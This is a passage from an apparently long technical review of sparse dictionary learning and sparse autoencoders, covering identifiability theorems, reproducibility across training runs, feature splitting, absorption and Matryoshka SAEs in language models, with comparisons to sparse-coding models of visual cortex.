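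On Gemma-2-2B, BeFOND beat the SAEs it was compared with at detecting a concept from a single latent and at changing one attribute without disturbing others. It kept improving as the dictionary grew from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents, while the SAEs largely levelled off. At the largest size, it needed about 6 million training tokens to match published SAEs trained on 8 billion at detecting concepts. The saving in computation is probably smaller than the saving in tokens, because BeFOND runs several steps of inference on each token.

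Better inference can therefore solve most of the recovery problem if the dictionary is already right, but it can't fix a wrong dictionary on its own. For language models, it will probably help most in training, where better coefficients can lead to a better dictionary. The size of that benefit is uncertain because BeFOND's comparison with SAEs on Gemma-2-2B doesn't separate the effects of competition from those of the new learning rule. BeFOND's higher scores also don't prove that its elements are closer to the model's own features.

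## When the data determine the dictionary

An algorithm can learn the right dictionary only if the data rule out the alternatives. If two different dictionaries describe the data equally well and equally sparsely, no algorithm can determine which of them generated the data.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, make this precise. Suppose that a dictionary D with n elements generated every data point as x = Da, with at most k nonzero coefficients in each a. Let B be any other dictionary of n elements that reproduces all the data exactly, using coefficients b of which at most k are nonzero. The dictionary D is identifiable if every such B satisfies

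D = BPS and b = PSa

where P changes the order of the elements and S changes their scale. Order and scale always remain open, because doubling an element and halving its coefficient leaves their product unchanged.

### Why sparseness can fix the directions

Suppose first that the coefficients are not sparse, and that each independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint distribution is the same in every direction, so applying any rotation R to the coefficients leaves it unchanged. The dictionaries D and DRᵀ therefore generate data with the same distribution, and no amount of data can distinguish them. Principal components analysis gives a single answer only because it requires the directions to be perpendicular, and the true components may not be.

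Now suppose that the elements are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and that only one is active at a time, so all the data lie on the two axes. A dictionary rotated by 45 degrees can still reproduce the point (3, 0), but it needs two active elements instead of one, with coefficients of 2.12 and −2.12. The sum of the coefficients' absolute values rises from 3 to 4.24. Sparseness rules out the rotation because the data are no longer alike in every direction.

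### Recovering coefficients from a known dictionary

Even with a known dictionary, an input may have several sparse descriptions. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its elements that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with no weight equal to zero, is zero. Every input has at most one description with k or fewer active elements if and only if

spark(D) > 2k

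The reason is that if two such descriptions a and b gave the same input, D(a − b) would be zero, and a − b has at most 2k nonzero entries.

The three elements at 120 degrees from the first section sum to zero, so their spark is 3 and the condition holds for only one active element. If two elements can be active, the coefficients (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) give the same input. Most SAEs forbid negative coefficients, which removes this particular ambiguity.

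Almost every dictionary in m dimensions has a spark of m + 1. For the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, that would make descriptions with up to 1,152 active elements unique. But checking the condition for a given large dictionary is generally infeasible, and a dictionary can satisfy it even if some of its elements are so nearly dependent that slight noise would cause them to be mistaken for one another.

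Mutual coherence is much easier to compute. For elements of length one, it is the largest overlap between any two:

μ = max |dᵢ · dⱼ|, for i ≠ j

David Donoho and Michael Elad proved in 2003 that the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ, so a sparse description is unique if

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

The same condition guarantees that minimising the sum of absolute values finds the sparsest code. The condition is very conservative. However evenly 73,728 elements are spaced in 2,304 dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least 0.0205, so the condition can cover at most 24 active elements. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated that Gemma-2-2B has about 200.

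A third condition, restricted isometry, also limits the effect of noise. It requires the lengths of Da and a to differ by at most a small percentage whenever a is sufficiently sparse. Random dictionaries satisfy it with high probability once m exceeds a constant times k log(n/k).

### Theorems about an unknown dictionary

Hillar and Sommer became interested in unknown dictionaries through a question about how brain areas communicate. Only a small fraction of the neurons in one area send fibres to another. If the first area represents something with a sparse pattern a, the second receives a shorter list of signals, x = Da, through wiring it has no information about. They asked whether the second area could recover a just by learning a sparse dictionary for the signals it receives. It could, up to order and scale, if the dictionary is identifiable.

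Hillar and Sommer used a random matrix to compress patches of photographs to half their original size, then learned a sparse dictionary for the compressed data. The dictionary's elements looked like noise, but correlating the coefficients with the original patches revealed the striped patterns familiar from V1 models, so a dictionary can be correct even when its elements look meaningless.

Their theorems assume that the spark exceeds 2k. If the data also include k + 1 samples with random strengths from every possible combination of k elements, the dictionary is identifiable with probability one. The total number of samples is

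(k + 1) × C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k elements from n. With ten elements and three active, this is 4 × 120 = 480.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see when two elements are active at a time:

1. All samples that use the same two elements lie in one plane.
2. A rival dictionary has a limited number of pairs. If the plane contains enough samples, the rival must use the same pair for at least two of them, so that pair spans the same plane.
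3. Two planes of the original dictionary that share an element meet along the line of that element. The rival's planes must meet there too, which forces it to have an element on that line.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, extended the result to noisy data. If a rival dictionary reproduces every sample to within a small enough error ε, its elements differ from the true ones by at most a constant times ε. They also showed that the data need not include every combination of elements, as long as each element appears in the same number of combinations and no other element appears in all the combinations that contain it. For nine elements arranged in a three-by-three grid, the three rows and three columns are enough, instead of all 84 combinations of three.

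The analyst can even overestimate the size of the dictionary. In the grid, each surplus element reduces the number of guaranteed recoveries by at most one, so a learner with 11 elements still finds at least seven of the nine. However, the proof requires many samples of each combination, and the number grows very quickly with k. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and in small simulations Garfinkle and Hillar found that a small fraction of the required samples was usually enough.

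### Whether language models meet the conditions

The theorems require activations that are sparse sums of dictionary elements, enough samples of the right combinations of elements, limited overlap between elements, and a learner that fits the data almost exactly. Each of these conditions is doubtful for language models.

#### Sparse sums with varying strengths

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that an SAE with 160 active latents explained 85% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's activations. The remaining 15% might reflect a poor SAE or parts of the activations that are not sparse. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem applies only when the error is below a threshold that is impractical to compute for a dictionary of this size.

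The strengths of the features matter too. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) considers a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of these six features needs two active elements to represent a blue square, while a dictionary of all nine combinations needs only one. The larger dictionary is sparser, although it contains none of the original features.

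Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that if the data include every combination of features at freely varying strengths, no dictionary can describe the data exactly with fewer active elements than the true one. A smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many active elements for some inputs. A "blue square" element covers only one ratio of blue to square, so a finite number of such elements can't cover all the ratios. The danger that a wrong dictionary will use fewer active elements is therefore greatest for features that are simply present or absent.

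#### Samples of rare and nested features

Choosing 80 active features from 16,384 gives about 10²¹⁸ possible combinations. Garfinkle and Hillar's weaker requirement helps, but rare features remain a problem. Two independent features that are each active on one token in 300,000 would occur together about once in 90 billion tokens.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B using different amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, only 2% of features closely matched the reference, and with 50 million, 29% did. Reconstruction quality approached the reference's with much less data, so good reconstruction does not show that the dictionary has stopped changing. The reference's features may also be wrong, and the comparison would not reveal this because it only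 measures agreement between SAEs.

Nested features leave an ambiguity that more data can't remove. Suppose that a feature for jazz is active only when a feature for music is. If their elements are j and u, and their coefficients are 1 and 2, then

2u + j = 3u + (j − u)

The two sides use different elements for jazz but are equally sparse. These data don't meet Garfinkle and Hillar's requirement because every combination that contains jazz also contains music. Peng and colleagues point out that the alternatives still agree on when each feature is active. The data can therefore determine which texts involve jazz without determining the direction that represents it.

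More encouragingly, they also prove that, under their assumptions, a dictionary too small for all the features still recovers those that occur much more often than all the omitted features combined. If a feature's frequency is proportional to the inverse square of its rank, a dictionary of 10,000 elements is guaranteed to recover on the order of 100 features. In simulations, far more were recoverable. The theorem assumes a suitable number of active elements and a loss within a constant factor of the best possible.

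#### Overlap and the optimum

Nelson and colleagues measured overlap only among elements likely to be active together, since other combinations don't affect the data. For each element in such a group, they in effect added up its squared overlaps with the others, then averaged the totals. A TopK SAE averaged 0.098 on artificial data with randomly chosen directions and 0.183 on the language model Pythia-160M. So elements that are active together in the language model's dictionary overlap more than random directions would, although the model's true features might overlap less than the learned elements do.

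The theorems also apply only to dictionaries that fit the data, and they don't guarantee that training will find one. SAE training can stop at a local optimum, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that even the global optimum can be wrong if L0 is too low.

### Tests with a known dictionary

The experiments in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* distinguish a failure of training from a lack of information in the data. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 active features on average, out of 3,200 features with random directions in a 100-dimensional space. The features were independent, which made the task easier than it would be in a language model. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents, matching the true values.

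As mentioned earlier, three types of SAE (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none of the features when all features were equally common. BatchTopK, for instance, explained about two thirds of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features (cosine similarity above 0.8). A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features from the same kind of data, so the data contained enough information and the other SAEs failed to use it. The true dictionary and coefficients would have explained all of the variance, so those SAEs were also far from the nearly exact fit that the theorems require.

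The proposed explanation is that TopK allows exactly 20 active latents for every input, whereas the other methods let the number vary, which allows more alternative solutions. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it separately from other differences between the methods. TopK's success also shows how conservative the coherence condition is. For 3,200 elements in 100 dimensions, the condition could guarantee recovery of at most five active features.

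In a second setting, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%. The recovered features were mostly the common ones. Peng and colleagues' theorem describes a similar bias toward common features, but here the dictionaries were large enough for every feature, so their size cannot explain the omissions.

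### Agreement between training runs

When the true dictionary is unknown, researchers can check whether SAEs trained from different random starting points, or seeds, learn the same elements. If two runs disagree, at least one has missed the unique correct dictionary, if one exists. But agreement doesn't prove that either run is right, because both might merge the same two features.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximise their average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if pairing by encoder weights and pairing by dictionary elements gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Two SAEs shared 42% of their latents on Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 latents each, and 30% on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 each. Even among nine SAEs trained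 on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in one appeared in none of the other eight.

Some latents without a partner were still easy to describe. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. An analyst with only one SAE would have no reason to suspect that another run might lack this latent.

Other SAEs have agreed much more closely. Paulo and Belrose cite earlier work, including a study by Leask and colleagues, where runs on GPT-2 shared more than 90% of their latents. Those SAEs had fewer latents and, instead of TopK, used a ReLU with a penalty on activity. In Paulo and Belrose's own tests, larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced agreement, while longer training increased it.

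Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated the chance that each latent would reappear in another run. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. Their comparison of SAE types shows that stability and reconstruction can conflict:

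| SAE type | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with activity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Removing unstable latents affected reconstruction and the model's predictions less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many unstable latents were removed to allow for their lower frequency. Unstable latents often activated on punctuation or fragments of words. More data reduced their number only up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion training tokens.

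The individual directions of these latents changed between runs, but together they occupied a similar part of the activation space each time, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had unrestricted directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. With eight features active at a time, SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. They also found the plane containing the other 20 but could not identify the individual features within it, and an element learned for one of these features reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This failure is what we would expect from the spark condition, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent.

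In GPT-2, the unstable latents had an effective dimension of about 60% of the full space, a much looser restriction than being confined to a plane. The artificial example therefore shows that this mechanism can cause instability, but, as Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the mechanism explains every unstable latent.

The agreement between models of V1 has a similar limit. Many algorithms learn striped patterns from photographs, which Garfinkle and Hillar took as a sign that these features might be canonical. But the comparisons with V1 concerned the range of shapes, not whether two runs learned the same stripe at the same position. Different runs could therefore reproduce the same family of features without reproducing its individual members.

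Peng and colleagues found considerable agreement even between SAEs trained on different texts. They used two models that produce embeddings, which are vectors that summarise whole texts. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across datasets, compared with at most 15% for principal components. This is good evidence that the common structure goes beyond simple correlations in the data, but many directions had no match.

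### Archetypal and identifiable SAEs

Restricting the directions available to a dictionary can make it more stable. In 2025, Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs, whose dictionary elements must lie in the convex hull of the data. Each element is a weighted average of real activations, with nonnegative weights. According to Nelson and colleagues, the restriction made the learned elements more similar between runs. But a feature that never occurs alone may have a direction outside the convex hull, so the restriction could exclude it.

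Nelson and colleagues prove that two encoders can use the same dictionary and reconstruct the data equally well, yet activate different latents. They therefore argue that stable dictionary elements are not enough, and they designed their identifiable SAE to stabilise the coefficients as well. It allows negative coefficients and penalises overlap between elements that are likely to be active together. A second version also replaces the one-pass encoder with one that takes five steps.

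They trained several runs of each version and measured the average similarity of matched elements. They also measured how much the sets of active latents overlapped, dividing the number active in both runs by the number active in either.

| Version | Element similarity, artificial data | Element similarity, Pythia-160M | Overlap of active latents, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
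| Negative coefficients allowed | 0.935 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Overlap penalty added | 0.933 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Five-step encoder added | 0.999 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On artificial data, the full method was almost perfectly stable. But these data favoured it because the true coefficients could be negative, and an ordinary TopK SAE would need two opposite elements for each true one. On Pythia-160M, just allowing negative coefficients gave the most stable results. The five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error but was less stable than the original TopK SAE. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution. If so, the theoretical conditions for identifiability are not the only obstacle.

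Gerasimov and colleagues pooled dictionary elements from many runs, removed near-duplicates, and used the most reproducible ones to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had more stable latents. The method requires several full training runs, and it would keep any mistake that most of them share.

Agreement between runs is also weaker evidence when they share a starting point. Nikita Balagansky and colleagues matched latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 using the Gemma Scope SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Google DeepMind interpretability team that every SAE in that collection started from the same random seed, and concluded that the matches probably depended on it. An SAE's loss can level off while its elements are still near their starting directions, which makes this more plausible, since two SAEs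 could agree because neither had moved far.

Nelson et al. and Gerasimov et al. avoided this problem by using different seeds. Different seeds may not be enough for archetypal SAEs, because if all runs build their elements from the same selected activations, some of their agreement will come from that selection rather than from training.

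## Dictionary size and the splitting of features

Most identifiability theorems assume that the learner knows roughly how many elements generated the data. Nobody knows this number for photographs or for a language model's activations, so the modeller has to choose the dictionary's size, and dictionaries of different sizes contain different elements.

### The expansion from thalamus to V1

Signals from the eyes reach V1 through the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay in the thalamus. V1 has many more neurons than the LGN, but published ratios vary widely. Turner, Berkes and Sahani (2008), in *Finding the optimal sparse, overcomplete model for natural images by model selection*, give a ratio of 100 to 300 V1 neurons per LGN neuron. Tang and colleagues cite theoretical work that uses a ratio of at least 200. Lörincz, Palotai and Szirtes (2012), in *Efficient Sparse Coding in Early Sensory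 Processing*, collected estimates of about 25 for cats and between 12 and 500 for macaques.

Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers count. The cat estimate compares V1's input fibres with its output fibres, not with all its neurons. Other counts cover a single pathway. *Contrast response in a comprehensive network model of macaque V1* estimates that only about 10 magnocellular LGN cells serve one hypercolumn, a patch of V1 about half a millimetre across. According to *A case study in the functional consequences of scaling the sizes*, the layer of the hypercolumn that receives this input has about 4,000 neurons. That gives about 400 neurons in that layer for each magnocellular LGN cell, before counting the other layers of V1. The ratio probably also varies across the visual field. In marmosets, V1 devotes more area to the centre of gaze than the density of retinal cells would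 predict, which *A simpler primate brain* attributes to greater divergence in the pathways from that region.

Even the lower estimates fit poorly with a theory of redundancy reduction, and Barlow came to accept that redundancy grows along the pathway. If V1 has 200 times as many neurons as the LGN, and each has the capacity of an LGN fibre, then V1's redundancy by his measure is at least 99.5%, even if its input has none.

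Sparse firing can avoid this redundancy, because a neuron that seldom fires can carry little information. An input fibre that fires in half of all short intervals, for example, carries one bit per interval. Two hundred neurons could carry the same bit without redundancy only if each fired in about one interval in 2,500.

The expansion is easier to explain under sparse coding, because with more elements available, each can be more specialised and an image needs fewer of them. Olshausen and Field proposed in 1997 that V1 might use an overcomplete code of this kind, and similar expansions occur in the fly's olfactory system and in the cerebellum. But a larger dictionary has drawbacks even if few units are active. Lörincz and colleagues note that the input must still reach every unit, and that more than half of the energy a spike uses may be consumed at the synapses that receive it. They add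 that most computational models can find the best sparse code only when the dictionary is at most two to eight times overcomplete, far below most estimates for V1.

### Image dictionaries of increasing size

In *Learning Overcomplete Representations*, Lewicki and Sejnowski (2000) argued that an overcomplete dictionary can match the distribution of the data more closely and so code it more efficiently. Suppose three sources generate data in a plane, along directions at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, and usually only one is active. A dictionary with elements at 0 and 120 degrees can reproduce every point, but a point one unit along the 60-degree direction needs both elements, each with a coefficient of 1. Adding an element at 60 degrees reduces the sum of the coefficients from 2 to 1.

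In *Learning real and complex overcomplete representations from the statistics of natural images* (2009), Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland examined how image dictionaries change as they grow. Their patches of 16 by 16 pixels had about 100 independent dimensions after filtering. A dictionary of 100 elements contained the familiar Gabor-like patterns, with bandwidths clustered around 1.5 octaves in spatial frequency and 40 degrees in orientation. They then trained dictionaries 2.5, 5 and 10 times as large, with 10%, 5% or 1% of the coefficients active.

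As the dictionaries became larger or sparser, the single cluster broke up. The largest and sparsest dictionary had three kinds of element:

- long, narrow ridges, which suit edges and contours
- round blobs of several sizes, which may suit corners and the ends of lines
- gratings with several stripes

The ridges and blobs covered the patch fairly evenly, but the gratings seemed to leave gaps. Each element's coefficient also depended on the other elements in the dictionary. For example, a blob overlaps with a long edge, but its coefficient stays at zero if a ridge describes the edge better. An inactive blob therefore doesn't show that the image lacks the blob's pattern.

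Reconstruction accuracy varied between these dictionaries, which complicates the comparison. In *Highly overcomplete sparse coding*, Olshausen (2013) compared dictionaries at a fixed accuracy. New kinds of element again appeared as dictionary size approached ten times overcomplete, and the sum of the coefficients' absolute values fell. The larger dictionaries were only modestly better at removing noise from images.

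Some neurons in V1 prefer patterns more complex than a Gabor function. One neuron that Tang and colleagues recorded responded most strongly to the lower rim of a cat's eye, and tests with artificial patterns confirmed that it preferred this curve. A small dictionary may have no element that matches such a neuron, even if a larger one would, so a modeller using the small one might wrongly conclude that sparse coding can't explain the neuron. The features that sparse coding predicts for V1 therefore depend on the dictionary's size.

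#### Letting the data choose the size

Statistical model selection offers a less arbitrary way to set the size. In *On Sparsity and Overcompleteness in Image Models* (2007), Berkes, Turner and Sahani gave their models more elements than they expected to need, with a prior that shrinks unnecessary elements to zero. On artificial data built to resemble natural images, the method recovered the true size of dictionaries with up to about twice as many elements as dimensions, and somewhat underestimated larger ones. It could find at most three times as many elements as dimensions.

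For natural images, the method kept only 1 to 1.3 times as many elements as dimensions. Very sparse models fitted the images best, but sparseness had only a weak effect on how many elements the method kept. Berkes and colleagues concluded that much larger dictionaries may overfit the images if the coefficients follow the assumed distribution. In 2008, Turner and colleagues went further and argued that linear sparse coding can't explain why V1's code is so overcomplete.

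Their estimate is well below the method's limit of three, so the limit alone doesn't explain the estimate. But they tested only one family of distributions for the coefficients, and its very sparse members allow implausibly extreme values. They also assumed that images are sums of independent elements. The result is therefore evidence against one explanation of V1's size, but it doesn't show that natural images contain few distinct structures.

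### Feature splitting

Language model dictionaries also change as they grow. In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a larger SAE replace one latent in a smaller one. For example, a latent for mathematics may split into latents for algebra and geometry. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that one Gemma Scope SAE had separate latents for tokens that begin with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". They consider such splits fairly harmless, because an analyst can easily find both latents and use them together. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes a less convenient outcome, in which an SAE has separate latents for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general.

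Splitting might reveal finer distinctions that the language model makes, but an SAE can also split features just to reduce its loss. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues (2025), who used data from two round clouds of points in a 100-dimensional space and counted each cloud as one true feature. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents still had a lower combined loss than the best dictionary with two. This held for every penalty weight they tested up to about 7, and it wasn't caused by too little data.

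This shows that a lower loss is not evidence that the extra latents are real features. However, the example depends on treating each point's position within its cloud as noise. Two latents can represent which cloud a point is in, but not where it is within that cloud. The larger dictionary probably lowers the loss by describing some of this variation, which might be meaningful in a language model.

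Makelov and colleagues also found splitting in GPT-2 Small. They studied sentences that mention two people and require the model to name the one who receives something. The two names can appear in only two orders, but the representation of their order was split across at least ten latents. Each was active on a small set of sentences with no obvious common theme.

### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice than splitting. In absorption, a latent seems to represent a general feature but does not activate on some inputs that contain it, because a more specific latent already includes the general feature's direction. Chanin and colleagues show that a sparsity penalty favours this when one feature, the child, occurs only when another, the parent, does.

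Take "starts with S" as the parent, with direction (1, 0), and the word "short" as the child, with direction (0, 1). Suppose that, out of every 100 tokens, 20 are other words that start with S and five are "short". The activations are then (1, 0) for the 20 words, (1, 1) for "short" and (0, 0) for everything else. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption in an SAE with two latents:

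- The parent latent has encoder weights (1, −δ) and dictionary element (1, 0).
- The child latent has encoder weights (0, 1) and dictionary element (δ, 1).

| δ | Parent and child latents for other S words | Parent and child latents for "short" | Reconstruction of "short" | Average sum of latents per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1) | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 1 | (0.5, 0) + (0.5, 1) = (1, 1) | 0.275 |
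| 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | (0, 0) + (1, 1) = (1, 1) | 0.25 |

The reconstruction is perfect in every row, but the penalty falls as δ rises. At full absorption, the parent latent does not activate on "short", although "short" starts with S.

The child's element grows longer as δ rises, but SAE training usually fixes every element's length at one. The child latent for "short" then has to be 1.41 at full absorption, and the average sum is about 0.27, still lower than 0.30. A more powerful encoder wouldn't prevent absorption either, because a full search for the sparsest coefficients minimises the same penalty. The two features here are at right angles, so absorption doesn't depend on superposition.

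Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training SAEs on artificial data with four orthogonal features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature (the child) occurred only with another (the parent), the parent's latent did not activate whenever the child was present, while the latents for the other two features were unaffected.

Absorption can also be partial. When the parent's strength varied, the parent latent had a value of 1 for the parent alone but 0.22 when both features were present at a strength of 1. If the parent's strength fell to 0.75 with the child present, the parent latent was zero. The child's element adds a fixed amount of the parent, and the parent latent can add more but can't subtract any. In another experiment, the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, and the parent latent still fell from 1 to 0.67 when both were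 present.

Similarly, the blobs in the image dictionaries are inactive because another element already describes their part of the image. Vision researchers usually consider this competition an advantage of sparse coding. It becomes a problem when an analyst treats a latent as a detector and assumes that a feature is absent whenever its latent is inactive. For example, a latent for deception could be inactive on the kinds of deception that have their own latents.

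### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues found the "short" example in an SAE trained on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Its main latent for words that start with S did well overall, with an F1 score of 0.81, but did not activate on "short". A latent for the word "short" activated instead. They located the direction for "starts with S" by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on labelled examples. The "short" latent's element was about a fifth as similar to this direction as the main latent's element, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount.

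They then set each latent to zero on "short" and measured how much the model's preference for the correct first letter fell. Shi and colleagues report that zeroing the "short" latent reduced this score by more than 6, while zeroing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. When Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. This is good evidence that the model uses the absorbed direction to spell the word.

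To estimate how often this happens, they looked for tokens the probe classified correctly but on which none of the latents for that letter activated. They counted a token as a case of absorption if one other latent had by far the largest effect on spelling and its element pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of tokens the probe classified correctly. Average rates reached about 0.35 and rose with the size and sparsity of the SAE. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including those for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B.

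These rates have several limitations:

- They depend on three thresholds that Chanin and colleagues set by hand, with no estimate of false positives.
- The test misses cases in which several latents absorb a feature together or the main latent is weakly active, so the true rates may be higher.
- It doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has moved the spelling information to another token.
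- It covers only first letters. Every word has a fixed first letter, so the child always implies the parent, which is the situation most favourable to absorption. Features of meaning may have more exceptions.

Making an SAE less sparse reduces absorption but causes other errors. SAEs with few active latents tended to miss words that start with a given letter, while SAEs with many tended to include words that don't. The first-letter latents were most accurate at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second half. These ranges are well below the L0 of 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated for the same model by other methods. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating their ranges as optimal because the best L0 varied by letter.

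### Hedging

An SAE with too few latents for all the features is prone to a different error, called hedging. It can reduce its reconstruction error by merging features that tend to occur together. The earlier latent for F that acquired 0.4 of G is an example. Shi and colleagues explain that hedging comes from the reconstruction term of the loss and gets worse as the dictionary shrinks. Absorption comes from the sparsity penalty and tends to get worse as the dictionary grows, so changing the size may just replace one error with the other.

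The language model may itself represent two correlated features of the text as one, in which case a merged latent describes the model correctly even though it doesn't match the features of the text. Reconstruction error alone can't distinguish this case from one in which the dictionary merges features that the model represents separately.

### Transplanted latents and dictionaries of dictionaries

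If SAEs found a language model's basic units, a larger SAE should contain the latents of a smaller one plus new ones. Leask and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 in two ways, which Shi and colleagues describe.

The first, called stitching, transplants latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Latents whose elements were unlike any in the smaller SAE improved its reconstruction. Adding all of them reduced the squared error by about 10%, so the smaller SAE had missed some information. The division between new and familiar latents is somewhat arbitrary, though, because similarity varied continuously and the researchers had to choose a cut-off.

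The second is the meta-SAE, an SAE trained on another SAE's dictionary elements instead of on activations. Leask and colleagues trained one with 2,304 latents on the 49,152 elements of a GPT-2 dictionary. It explained 55% of the variance in the elements with about four active latents per element. In related work, Bart Bussmann and colleagues broke down a latent for Einstein into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Absorption would produce the "starts with E" part, since a latent for a name can absorb the direction for its first letter.

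These decompositions suggest that many latents are combinations of simpler ones, but they don't show that the simpler parts are the model's own units. The meta-SAE left almost half of the variance unexplained. It also describes only the dictionary's weights, and the researchers didn't test whether its latents predict activations or the effects of interventions. A meta-SAE is also a sparse dictionary whose size the analyst chose, so it too could split or merge features.

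### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs are designed to keep general features intact as the dictionary grows. They arrange the latents in nested groups, such as the first 2,000, the first 8,000 and all 32,000. Training requires each group to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents.

In the example of "short", suppose the smallest group contains only the parent latent. If the latent is active on "short", this group reconstructs (1, 1) as (1, 0), with a squared error of 1. If it is inactive, the group reconstructs (1, 1) as (0, 0), with a squared error of 2. Turning the latent off therefore adds 1 to the error but reduces the sparsity penalty by at most λ, so full absorption doesn't lower the total loss when λ is small.

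The smallest group is also a very small dictionary, which encourages hedging. In this example, one in five tokens that start with S is "short". If the parent latent has a value of 1 for every token that starts with S, the element with the lowest error for this group is (1, 0.2), which contains some of the child. The larger group pulls the element back towards (1, 0), so it ends up between the two.

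These SAEs do substantially better on benchmarks. Bussmann and colleagues tested them on Gemma-2-2B and reported less absorption and better results at removing a chosen concept, with slightly worse reconstruction. Adam Karvonen and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off using SAEBench, a set of eight evaluations, and the advantage in separating concepts grew with dictionary size. However, Shi and colleagues point out that the SAEs in SAEBench were all trained on the same amount of data, not with the same amount of computation, and that each dictionary was evaluated only once.

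In the tests with known features described earlier, Matryoshka SAEs did best in *SynthSAEBench*, whose features include hierarchies, but failed in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, whose features were independent. Nesting may therefore help mainly when the data have a nested structure, though neither study tested this explanation.

Shi and colleagues also object that Matryoshka training imposes a hierarchy instead of discovering one. The analyst chooses the number and sizes of the groups before seeing the features. A latent may end up in the smallest group because it is common and helps reconstruction, whether or not the language model treats it as more general than the others. Some features, such as colour and shape, don't form a hierarchy. *Tree SAE* proposes learning the hierarchy during training, which would address part of this objection. But even a learned hierarchy describes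 the dictionary, and we would need further evidence that the language model uses it.

### Whether there is a right number of features

The question of how many features there are has a definite answer if a finite list of components generated the data and the data meet the conditions for identifiability. It's unclear whether such a list exists for photographs. In Berkes and colleagues' study, the preferred dictionary size depended on the assumed distribution of the coefficients, and Olshausen's much larger dictionaries contained new kinds of element. Counting neurons doesn't settle the question for V1 either, because several neurons may represent the same feature and one neuron may respond to several.

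Reconstruction error gives no clear stopping point for language models. Joshua Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of variance that SAEs of different sizes left unexplained at one layer of Gemma 2 9B. For n latents, it is

0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317)

This gives about 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for a million. The improvement slows gradually, with no sudden change to show when the dictionary has enough latents. The best size also depends on the test. In models trained on board games, larger dictionaries better represented the state of the board, but standard measures that use no labels didn't detect the difference. A feature that varies continuously, such as the position of an edge, can occupy as many latents as the analyst allows.

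It is more useful to ask whether two latents affect the language model's later layers differently. If changing the latent for lowercase "l" always had the same effect on those layers as changing the latent for uppercase "L", one latent would be enough to describe that part of the computation. If the effects differed, the split would reflect a distinction that the model uses. Shi and colleagues found no study that establishes such a difference for the ten or more latents that together represent the order of the names in GPT-2 Small.

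## Sparse codes from random wiring in olfaction and the cerebellum

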